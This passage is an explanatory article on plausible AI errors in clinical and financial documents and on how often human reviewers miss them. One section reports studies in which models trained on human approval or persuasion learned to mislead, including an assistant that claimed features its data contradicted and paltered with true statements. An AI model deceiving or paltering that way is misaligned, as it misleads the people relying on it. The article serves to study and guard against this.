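# Plausible but harmful AI outputs: numerical errors and selective emphasis that reviewers miss

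## What makes an AI error plausible

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar tools, generate text by predicting likely words. Hospitals use them to draft clinical notes and replies to patients, and investment firms use them to summarize company filings. Usually a person reads the draft before anyone acts on it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says this shifts the clinician's job from making decisions to reviewing machine output, and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

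A plausible error is an error in a well-written output that nothing in the output's style, format or order of magnitude reveals. It can be a wrong number or a slanted selection of true statements. Such errors are harder to catch than a garbled sentence or a patient weight of 7,000 kg, which almost anyone would notice.

### A wrong number and a slanted selection

Suppose a patient who weighs 68 kg needs a blood thinner at 1 mg per kilogram, but an AI-drafted note has the two digits swapped, giving a weight of 86 kg and a dose of 86 mg. The dose is 26% too high, but the error is plausible because 86 kg is an ordinary adult weight and the dose is correct for that weight.

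People make the same error without AI. Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, reviewed 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania healthcare facilities and listed transposed numbers among the ways a patient's weight is recorded incorrectly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a larger error, in which a nurse recorded a weight of 125 pounds as 125 kilograms and a patient with a brain bleed received more than twice the necessary amount of enoxaparin, an anti-clotting drug. A weight of 125 kg is high but plausible, so the error could go unnoticed.

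The other kind of error is selective emphasis, which means choosing or ordering true statements so that they support a different conclusion from the one the full source supports. The source is the record the system worked from, such as a patient chart, a company filing or a data table. Suppose a filing reports that sales rose 12%, that the company opened two plants, and that the customer who buys 40% of its output is leaving. A summary that mentions only the sales and the plants contains no false sentence, but an investor who relies on it may well buy shares they probably would not buy after reading the filing.

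Lawyers call this a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court defined half-truths as statements that are true as far as they go but leave out "critical qualifying information". The Court distinguished them from pure omissions, in which the speaker says nothing and nothing gives the silence a special meaning. In the Court's example, reported by SCOTUSblog, a child who eats a whole cake makes a pure omission by keeping quiet about it, but tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert. Credit Slips' *The Supreme Court Invites Bank Fraud Sophistry* (2025) quotes an example from a later case, in which a doctor truthfully claims to have done a hundred operations of some kind when 99 of the patients died. Omissions from a summary nearly always count as half-truths, because readers take a summary to cover the whole source and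 assume that whatever is missing did not matter.

The legal comparison is limited when it comes to intent. Langevoort (2025), in *Half-Truths in Corporate Disclosure*, discusses paltering, a psychologists' term for "actively making truthful statements to create a mistaken impression". Paltering usually requires a speaker who wants to mislead, but an AI summary can be just as slanted without anyone intending it. According to *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), even a slight change in the wording of a request can shift a model's emphasis or make it omit a crucial detail. Asking who stood to gain therefore doesn't help a reviewer, who has to examine the selection of facts itself.

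### Why polish stopped being a sign of care

Polished prose used to be a rough sign that a human writer had been careful. Clear, specific prose takes people time to write, and those who had spent time on the prose had probably spent some on the content too.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied a related problem on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. Before LLMs spread, a more tailored application predicted more effort by the applicant, and effort predicted whether that person would finish the job. Employers therefore favored tailored applications, and one standard deviation more tailoring improved the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the work.

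Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform and found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool arrived in April 2023. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell which applicants had used it, so those who still wrote their own letters lost the benefit of doing so.

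In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of later publication when the text showed no sign of LLM help, but with a lower chance when it did. This is a correlation based on an imperfect detector that analyzes only abstracts, and the data end in June 2024.

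None of these studies measured whether particular facts were right, which is what matters to someone reviewing a dose. AHRQ notes that developers optimize LLMs to predict the next likely word, not to verify facts, so the errors often come in a confident and convincing tone. A clean look is informative only if it is more common in good work than in bad. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of careful human drafts look clean and 40% of careless ones do. A clean look then doubles the odds that the writer took care. If 99% of both accurate and inaccurate AI drafts look clean, a clean look doesn't change the odds that a draft is accurate.

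Readers may still react to polish. The software company Atlassian ran an experiment with 903 office workers, reported in its *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*. Reviewers of an AI-polished proposal were less likely to notice its flaws than reviewers of the rough version.

### What exposes an error

A draft's appearance is no guide to whether it contains errors, so the table sorts errors by what a reviewer needs to detect them. Some can be detected from the output alone. Others require the source or reference material, meaning outside material that shows whether a statement can be right, such as a formulary (a list of approved drugs, often with dosing rules), a guideline or an accounting standard. The table also shows how well casual inspection, which is reading an output for sense and tone without opening the source or reference material, detects each class of error.

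| What exposes the error | Example | Can casual inspection reach it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another statement in the same output | The weight is 68 kg in the patient history and 86 kg in the dosing line | Yes, if the reader compares the two |
| The source | The weight is 86 kg throughout the output and 68 kg in the chart | No |
| Domain knowledge or reference material | The weight matches the chart, but the dose follows the wrong rule for the drug | Only where the reader already knows the rule |
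| Only a knowledge of what the source contained | The company summary leaves out the departing customer | No |

The same error can fall into different classes depending on whether it is repeated. A reviewer can catch swapped digits in one line of a note by comparing that line with the rest of the note, but if the same swapped digits appear throughout, the reviewer has to check the chart. So a consistent output can be harder to review than an inconsistent one.

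The Pennsylvania reports contain human errors of most of these types, and they show that people don't always catch errors that are easy to check. In one case, the record gave a patient's weight in both pounds and kilograms, but the conversion was off by 10 kg. Anyone with a calculator could have found the error from the record alone, but nobody did before the patient had received a dose of chemotherapy.

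In another case, staff ran a drip of heparin, also an anti-clotting drug, at 1,476 units an hour, calculated as 18 units per kilogram per hour for a weight of 82 kg. The patient weighed 68 kg and should have received 1,224 units an hour. Both weights are ordinary and the multiplication is correct, so even an attentive reader could not have found the error from the order alone. It came to light only when the nurse provided a new weight.

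Some errors can be caught with knowledge almost everyone has, while others require knowledge few people have. Any reader should find a recorded weight of 400 kg odd, yet the patient, who actually weighed 114 kg, still received the drug and developed a heart rhythm disturbance. Another patient received a dose of the antiviral drug acyclovir based on actual body weight, and the patient's kidneys failed. The infectious disease team said the dose should have been based on ideal body weight, which is the weight expected for a person of that height. A reviewer could have checked the weight against the chart and found that it matched, because the error was in which weight was used. Only someone who knew the dosing rule or looked it up would have seen the error.

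Checking an output against its source has another weakness. It shows only that the two match, and the source can itself be wrong. Bailey and colleagues include an emergency department scale that read 10 kg too low, so a nurse who weighed the patient twice got the same wrong weight both times. AHRQ's *Weighty Mistake* describes how a wrong weight in a child's record can carry over into later prescriptions with little to stop it.

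Omissions may look like a variety of source error, but the usual comparison does not find them. A reviewer who takes each sentence of the company summary and looks it up in the filing will find every sentence confirmed. The departing customer turns up only if the reviewer starts from the filing and asks what the summary lacks. The danger is real enough in practice: Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, found that AI summaries of company disclosures could stay factually correct, drop the caveats and so produce a decision flip, a case in which a reader of the summary decides differently from a reader of the full source. (The readers in that study were themselves AI models.)

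### Miss rate, false alarm rate and automation bias

Two rates measure how well a reviewer or checking tool performs. The miss rate is the share of errors not flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items flagged.

Suppose a report contains 100 figures, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer flags 6 of the wrong figures and 9 of the correct ones. The reviewer has missed 4 of the 10 errors, a miss rate of 40%, and has raised false alarms on 9 of the 90 correct figures, a false alarm rate of 10%. The two rates have different denominators and are easy to mix up. Although the false alarm rate is only 10%, most of the flags (9 of 15) are mistaken because correct figures are so much more common than wrong ones.

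Neither rate means much alone. Someone who flags nothing has a false alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%, but still judges 90 of the 100 figures correctly. Flagging everything reverses both rates but saves no work. Omissions count among the errors present only if somebody has gone through the source and listed what the output should have contained. Without that list, a review can show a low miss rate even if it overlooked every piece of selective emphasis.

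One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking or judgement. The formal research definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the machine did not point it out. (An omission error here is the reviewer's mistake, not a fact missing from a summary.) Both types appeared in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and also acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors dramatically, so distrusting every alert would have meant losing that benefit.

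Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, the poor monitoring that sets in when a system is nearly always right. It associates automation bias particularly with time pressure and heavy workload. Polished output probably also makes reviewers less critical. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation spares the reader the effort of working out an alternative, which makes uncritical acceptance more likely. This is more a proposed mechanism than a measured effect, but it fits what happened to Atlassian's reviewers.

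### When an error is decisive

An error is decisive if correcting it would change what somebody does. An error's size is a poor guide to whether it is decisive, because many decisions depend on whether a number is above or below a threshold.

With enoxaparin, a small numerical error can change the dose when a much larger one does not. The kidneys clear the drug, and doctors judge kidney function by creatinine clearance, an estimate in millilitres per minute of how fast the kidneys filter out a waste product. According to the US label, reproduced in NDCList's *Enoxaparin Sodium Injection*, patients with a clearance below 30 need a different dosing regimen. Between 30 and 80, the label recommends no adjustment, only careful observation for bleeding. If the true clearance is 28 and an AI-drafted note has 32, the error of 4 leads to the wrong regimen, whereas a note that has 75 instead of 45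 is off by 30 and the dose stays the same.

The swapped digits in the opening example can cause an error here too. Cockcroft–Gault, a common formula for creatinine clearance, gives an estimate proportional to body weight, so entering 86 kg instead of 68 kg would raise a correct estimate of 26 to about 33 and put the patient above the threshold.

In finance the corresponding idea is materiality. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, accepted the rule of thumb among companies and auditors that a misstatement under 5% does not matter, but only as a first step. A misstatement is material if it would probably have changed or influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the report. A small one can do that when it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations or affects whether a company complies with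 the terms of a loan. If a lender allows debt of up to 4 times annual earnings and the true ratio is 4.1, a summary that gives 3.9 conceals a breach with an error of about 5%. If the true ratio is 1.5, a summary that gives 2.5 is off by two thirds, but the company complies with that loan term either way. The staff also wanted misstatements considered together, since several that are harmless individually can mislead in combination.

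Many wrong numbers turn out to be harmless. An earlier Pennsylvania review, *Medication Errors* (2009), notes that a 20-pound difference in an adult's weight may not cause a problem. Of the 1,291 reports that Bailey and colleagues analysed, about three quarters described errors that reached the patient, and 11 described harm. These reports cover only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so the true proportion of harm is unknown. But 8 of the 11 reports of harm involved high-alert medications, the drugs most likely to cause serious harm when used in error.

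## How AI systems produce errors that look right

An LLM predicts the digits of a dose or a revenue figure just as it predicts the words around them. Without a connected calculator or database, no separate step looks the number up. A wrong figure tends to have the right format and unit and fall within the normal range, because the model is more likely to predict figures with those features.

A step is suspect when the text a model is likely to write can differ from the correct text. Such steps include copying figures during a rewrite, choosing between similar figures, expanding abbreviations, supplying values missing from the source, and editing the same document many times.

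### Copying, choosing and expanding

When someone asks an LLM to shorten one paragraph of a discharge letter, it often writes out the whole letter again. It could introduce an error in any dose or date, including those in paragraphs that nobody wanted changed. A reviewer who reads only the shortened paragraph will miss errors elsewhere in the letter.

Models also tend to change more than the task needs. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on programs containing a bug with a known minimal fix and measured how much else the models changed. Many fixed the bug but also restructured calculations or added checks. GPT-5.5 at its high setting fixed 82% of the programs on the first attempt, but its unneeded changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. Programmers can at least run tests on a rewritten program, but there are no such tests for a discharge letter.

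A model can also change too little when it edits a document. If a clinician corrects a weight from 86 kg to 68 kg, the dose that depends on it has to change too, and so does any later sentence that repeats either number. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models can carry one changed fact through the rest of a scientific manuscript.

Choosing the wrong period or unit is harder to spot because the number does appear in the source. A company filing may list revenue for the quarter, for the nine months to date and for the same two periods a year earlier, all in one row, with "in thousands" written once at the top. If the model reports the nine-month figure as the quarter's, a reviewer who searches the filing for the number will find it, but in the nine-month column. A clinical summary can make the same mistake by giving a kidney test result from the previous admission as today's. The size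 of a unit error affects whether a reviewer notices it. Pounds taken for kilograms give a believable adult weight, as in the enoxaparin case, but thousands taken for millions will only get past a reader who has no idea how big the company is.

An LLM makes a similar choice when it expands an abbreviation. "MS" in a chart can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. The LLM tends to choose the expansion most common in similar text, which is usually right but is wrong for the patient with the less common condition. Spelling the term out also removes the ambiguity that might have prompted a reader to check. Errors of this kind occurred in a hospital trial described in the next section.

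### Filling gaps with typical values

Readers expect an earnings summary to give revenue, growth and cash flow, and a clinic note to give a blood pressure. If the source lacks one of these values, the correct output leaves it out or reports it as missing. But most finished documents of these kinds contain the value, so a language model is often more likely to write a typical number.

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows how strong this pull can become. Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (trained it further on a narrow set of examples). It is a small model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained one version on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and another on financial writing plus 500 questions and answers about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises. The original model and both new versions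 then summarized the same 240 texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from real annual reports.

Half of the texts were what Li and Liu call weakly grounded, which means they contained no absolute amounts, though they could contain percentages. Any sum of money in a summary of such a text must be invented. The original model included an invented sum in 1 of its 120 summaries. The version trained on financial writing did so in 96.7% of its summaries, and the version trained on both financial writing and calculations did so in 90.0%.

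One input was a passage about Nvidia's data center revenue, which had grown by 142%. The original model repeated that figure. The version trained on financial writing gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million, none of which was in the passage. Anyone who follows Nvidia would see that the revenue is far too small, but the same sentence about a less familiar company would look plausible.

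Some figures in the summaries came from the model's training rather than the input. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the version trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those by the other version, even though the inputs were unrelated. Li and Liu call this template injection. The repetition is visible only across multiple summaries, so someone who reviews many from one system should be suspicious of a figure that keeps coming back.

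Li and Liu sort invented claims into three levels of detectability:

| Level | Example | What finding it takes | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Trained on writing, Q&A and calculations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | A search for currency signs next to numbers | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | Extracting each number and looking for it in the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
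| Covert-implicit | "revenue increased" | Understanding what the claim means | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

Each percentage is the share of summaries with at least one flagged claim. "Overt" describes how easily software finds the claim. USD 1.3 billion in an earnings summary looks ordinary to a human reader, so even the overt inventions are plausible errors. The same amount can count at both of the first two levels, so the rows don't add up to a total.

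The detector behind these figures raises false alarms. Most of what it flagged in the original model's summaries was correct: amounts copied accurately from real annual reports, and faithful paraphrases such as "remained stable". This makes the rates for texts that contain amounts somewhat less reliable. The results for weakly grounded texts are more reliable because no amount given in those summaries could have been right.

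The abstract also gives 98% for the third model where the body of the paper gives 90.8%. Li and Liu's own counts, 218 of 240 summaries, support the lower figure. (Their counts for the original model add up to 15 of 240, or 6.3%, where the table has 5.4%.)

Better arithmetic did not solve the problem. A version trained only on calculation exercises came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of test problems, compared with none for the original. But the model whose training mix included these exercises invented more amounts overall than the one trained on writing alone. Li and Liu attribute this to the exercises teaching the model how to produce numbers but not when to leave them out. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, they trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing only, and its overt rate was 64.6%. This version often repeated one sentence until it ran out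 of space, which left less room for inventions and weakens the comparison. The mix with calculations also included questions and answers, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

These results come from one small model with lightweight fine-tuning, so the rates shouldn't be applied to other systems. Li and Liu expect that larger models might show more restraint, or might invent values that fit the company better. The mechanism is still a good reason to look first at any figure that has no counterpart in the source, and to be wary of assuming that a system trained on financial or clinical documents is more accurate because it sounds more professional.

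### What repeated edits do to a document

Small copying errors could add up if a document goes through many rewrites. Suppose a model copies each figure correctly 99.9% of the time and a report has 200 figures. The chance that every figure is still correct is 82% after one rewrite, but only about 2% after 20 rewrites in a row.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, their benchmark of delegated document work in 52 professional domains, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. The documents are real and run to 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or a few pages each. Each comes with related files that the task does not require, as in an ordinary work folder.

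Judging an edit normally requires someone to prepare the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using pairs of edits that cancel out. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. The model receives each instruction in a fresh session, and each round trip starts from the result of the previous one. Ten round trips make 20 interactions, with no human correction.

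A program written for each domain then compares the final document with the original. It breaks both into parts and scores how well the parts match, from 0 to 100%. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g, or reordering the ingredients, does not lower it.

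| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with at least one large failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Laban and colleagues report that the first three models, which were the best in the test, had an average loss of 25% after 20 interactions. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%.

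Large failures, meaning single round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points, account for about 80% of the total loss, so the small, steady errors in the calculation above are not the main problem. Models returned the document almost intact in some rounds and then damaged it badly in another. A clean early check is therefore weak evidence about later rounds. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two interactions but ended at 48.3% and 64.1%.

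When weaker models damaged a document, they mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly corrupted content that they left in place. Corruption is harder for a reviewer to notice because it doesn't shorten the document as a deletion does. Laban and colleagues also asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely the returned documents matched the originals, and it tended to score damaged documents too high because they still resembled the originals.

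Results also depended on the type of edit and document. Edits that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting, merging or sorting items into categories, did more damage than local wording changes. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with a score of at least 98%, the level Laban and colleagues treat as ready for delegation. Models generally did worse on ordinary prose and on specialized documents, including earnings statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains.

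Longer documents, longer chains of edits and irrelevant files all increased the loss. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% with 1,000-token documents and 59.9% with 10,000-token documents. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%. When Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 interactions, the score dropped below 60% and was still falling.

Laban and colleagues found that four GPT models did worse when given a basic harness, software that let them read files, write files and run code. Scores fell by 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. With these tools, a model can search and replace or run a program instead of writing out the whole document, but the models often wrote the files out anyway. The tools also gave them much more text to process.

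### What the 25% means

The 25% is an average loss of similarity after 20 unreviewed interactions. It does not mean that a quarter of the figures were wrong, or that one request ruins a quarter of a document. After two interactions, the three best models had lost 3 to 6 points.

The score also doesn't measure harm, because it depends on weights that the designers chose. Losing all the tips from a recipe would lower the score by 20 points, even though the recipe would still work. One wrong dose in a long document might lower it very little, so a document that scores 98% can still contain a decisive error.

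The method can't show whether the first or the second edit of a pair caused the damage, and it doesn't test whether the first edit was any good. In a check of more than 12,000 steps, models carried out only part of the instruction about one time in six. A half-finished edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may somewhat overstate the models' performance. On the other hand, making 20 edits without anyone checking them is a harsher test than most office work.

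Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* responds to discussion of the team's paper. It calls the benchmark a stress test that does not measure task completion or user satisfaction, and gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19–34%. It also stresses that the harness was simple and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialized tools. That is plausible, but the reply contains no measurements of such systems.

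The best models tested on DELEGATE-52 date from early 2026, and published scores for later models are hard to find. Later models are probably better, since the GPT models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a current system's error rate, but reviewers still have good reason to compare the final version of a document with the original rather than with the previous version, particularly after it has been split, merged or reorganized.

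### How training on approval favors convincing errors

The errors described so far occur even without an incentive to produce them. The way developers train models to be helpful also causes errors. After the initial training, most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to give more of the kinds they rate highly.

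The reward depends on what the rater believes. Raters who can check an answer will mostly reward correct ones, but those who can't will give a convincing wrong answer as much credit as a right one, and may mark down a correct answer that is hesitant or unwelcome. They are in the same position as reviewers who rely on casual inspection, so training on their ratings will tend to remove the errors that casual inspection catches and leave the rest.

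In 2024, the concern that training could teach models to mislead people was still largely theoretical. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested for this after standard training, with no attempt to make the models mislead, and reported that the trained models did mislead the human subjects.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a simulated shop. An AI assistant helped a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant's data listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or gave no information about it. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training on immediate user satisfaction.

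Before the training, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its data showed the opposite, and in 20.9% of cases where the data didn't show either way. After the training, the rates were 67.9% and 84.5%. Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80% of answers getting the top rating. The assistant had not lost the information, because in multiple-choice tests its estimates of what was true had changed much less than its claims had.

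Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, also became more common after the training, and its estimated harm to the customer nearly doubled. The estimated harm from unsupported claims stayed about the same. Paltering was then the most damaging habit, and a sentence-by-sentence fact check would miss it because each statement is true. An AI judge labelled the paltering, and human raters agreed poorly with one another about such labels, so these results are less certain than the ones about product features.

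A later study of persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), supports this. It found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to use plenty of information, and it lowered the share of accurate claims made by the most persuasive models. Reviewers may therefore trust a draft full of factual claims more than they should.

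*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained small Qwen models by rewarding them only for changing someone's belief. When the models played one of the test games against a stubborn opponent, fabricated claims rose from about 1 per game to more than 6 after 100 training steps.

The shop and Qwen experiments used small models and rewarded satisfaction or persuasion in a deliberately one-sided way. Commercial developers also reward answers that a program can verify, so the rates are a poor guide to any current product. But the results point in a consistent direction, so reviewers should pay extra attention to statements that the reader would be glad to hear and can't easily check, especially when the source doesn't address them.

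### Accident, request or deception

Readers can't tell from a slanted output alone why it is slanted. For example, if a company summary leaves out a departing customer, the model may simply have dropped that sentence when condensing the filing, as often happens with caveats.

A summary may also be slanted because someone asked for it to be. An analyst may have requested "the case for buying" and then passed the summary on without mentioning the request. The instruction can also come from the organization that runs the system, and the reader never sees it. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, every kind of misleading language they measured became more common. Giving models a political viewpoint had a similar effect, with paltering by Llama-3.3-70b rising from 0% to 19% of answers.

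In deliberate deception, the model gives a false or slanted account to pursue a goal that neither its user nor its developer set.

The boundaries are not sharp. The shopping assistant made claims that conflicted with its own estimates, although nobody asked it to make false claims and its developers did not intend them. Liang and colleagues call this deception, while Wen and colleagues would call misleading behavior that emerges from ordinary training unintended.

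A reviewer can correct the text without knowing the cause, but the cause affects what to do next. The evidence for it lies outside the text, in the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and other outputs from the same system. If the analyst asked for one side of the case, labeling the summary as one-sided or making a new request will fix the problem. If the request was neutral and the system keeps omitting the same kind of bad news, someone also needs to check the earlier summaries.

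## How often human reviewers miss such errors

Reviewers miss many plausible errors. In the studies described here, the miss rate ranges from under 10% to over 70%, depending heavily on the kind of error and on what the reviewer was trying to do. Calculating a miss rate requires knowing where the errors are, so most researchers plant errors at known places, while others compare drafts with the final documents.

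### Replies to patients

In a simulation described in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

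PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that its 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the four erroneous drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Just five caught the ketoacidosis, although its signs were textbook.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft without any edits. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A hospital that judged its reviewers by whether they edit drafts would overlook these misses.

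In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that a review works.

The study covered only four errors and 20 people, and no real patient depended on the answers. Nobody reviewed the same errors in drafts attributed to a human colleague, so the results can't show how much of the miss rate was due to AI. The average also gives a misspelled drug name the same weight as a missed emergency.

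### Discharge documents

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an LLM and reviewed by a clinician. The analysis covers 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

The model added 22 statements that the records did not support, and the clinicians missed 4 of them (18%). It also expanded 22 abbreviations incorrectly, and the clinicians missed 16 of those (73%). With so few errors of each kind, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 40% for the additions and from 50% to 89% for the abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, but they may be too narrow, because they treat each error as independent when one draft can contain several.

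A likely explanation for the gap is that a clinician who has just seen the child doesn't remember an invented finding, and so stops at it. A wrong expansion corresponds to something in the chart, so the clinician expects to see something at that point in the text. General carelessness or trust in AI can't easily explain the gap, because both kinds of error came from the same drafts in the same department.

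Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. As in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, plenty of editing went on while errors survived.

The assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, even though at least 16 wrong expansions got past the reviewers. This is the best evidence here that a high miss rate doesn't necessarily mean serious harm. But only 58 of the records started as AI drafts, so the true rate of serious discrepancies among such records could still be up to about 5%. The trial also covered only one department and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

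### Diagnoses with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which participants reviewed recommendations rather than documents. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

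Three physicians who did not know which group each participant belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

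Those figures probably understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were correct. If the scores average all six cases, and the flawed group did as well as the other group on the three unaltered ones, it scored about 62% on the three altered cases on both measures. Wrong advice therefore lowered scores considerably, but the physicians still got more than half of those cases right. Some of them may not have seen the wrong advice, since consulting it was voluntary and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants did.

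This measures damage to decisions, so it doesn't translate directly into a miss rate. The training did not fully protect the physicians, and without an untrained group for comparison, it is unclear whether it helped. A separate trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues with 72 similarly trained physicians.

### Financial documents

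There is less comparable evidence from finance. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors, to test how well LLMs find mistakes. For a human comparison, two second-year finance students reviewed 100 of them. The table gives the students' average miss rate for each kind of error, with an example from the benchmark.

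| Kind of error | Example | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | An event dated April 31 | 39% |
| Financial domain knowledge | A company raises equity "through debt financing" | 55% |
| Financial reasoning | The text gives passenger growth as 10.9%, the table as 5.7% | 56% |

The students were not experts, and an experienced analyst would probably miss fewer of the domain errors. It is less clear that experience would help with an impossible date like April 31. About one in six of the errors the students reported was a false alarm or otherwise didn't count. He and colleagues credited a model with finding an error only if it identified the right sentence and named the right error type. If they scored the students the same way, some of the "missed" errors were ones the students had noticed but misclassified.

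One planted calculation error shows why reviewers miss errors that are easy to check. A document gives annual demand for hip joint systems as 285,995 units and divides it into three types, with 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042 units. The last number should be 10,428. Adding the three would reveal the discrepancy, but 1,042 looks as plausible as 10,428, and a reader following the sense of the passage has no reason to add them.

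The benchmark also leaves out the errors that matter most when the reviewer has only the output. GPT-4o generated the errors, and five financial experts then removed any that a reader could not infer from the context. A reader could therefore find every remaining error using only the document and, in some cases, financial knowledge. A figure copied wrongly from the source and then used consistently would not have qualified. The students also did not have to notice missing caveats or a slanted choice of facts.

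### Dictated notes, where review removed most errors

The most encouraging figures come from older software. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers transcribed each recording themselves and compared all three versions with their transcript. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, billing or legal position.

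| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
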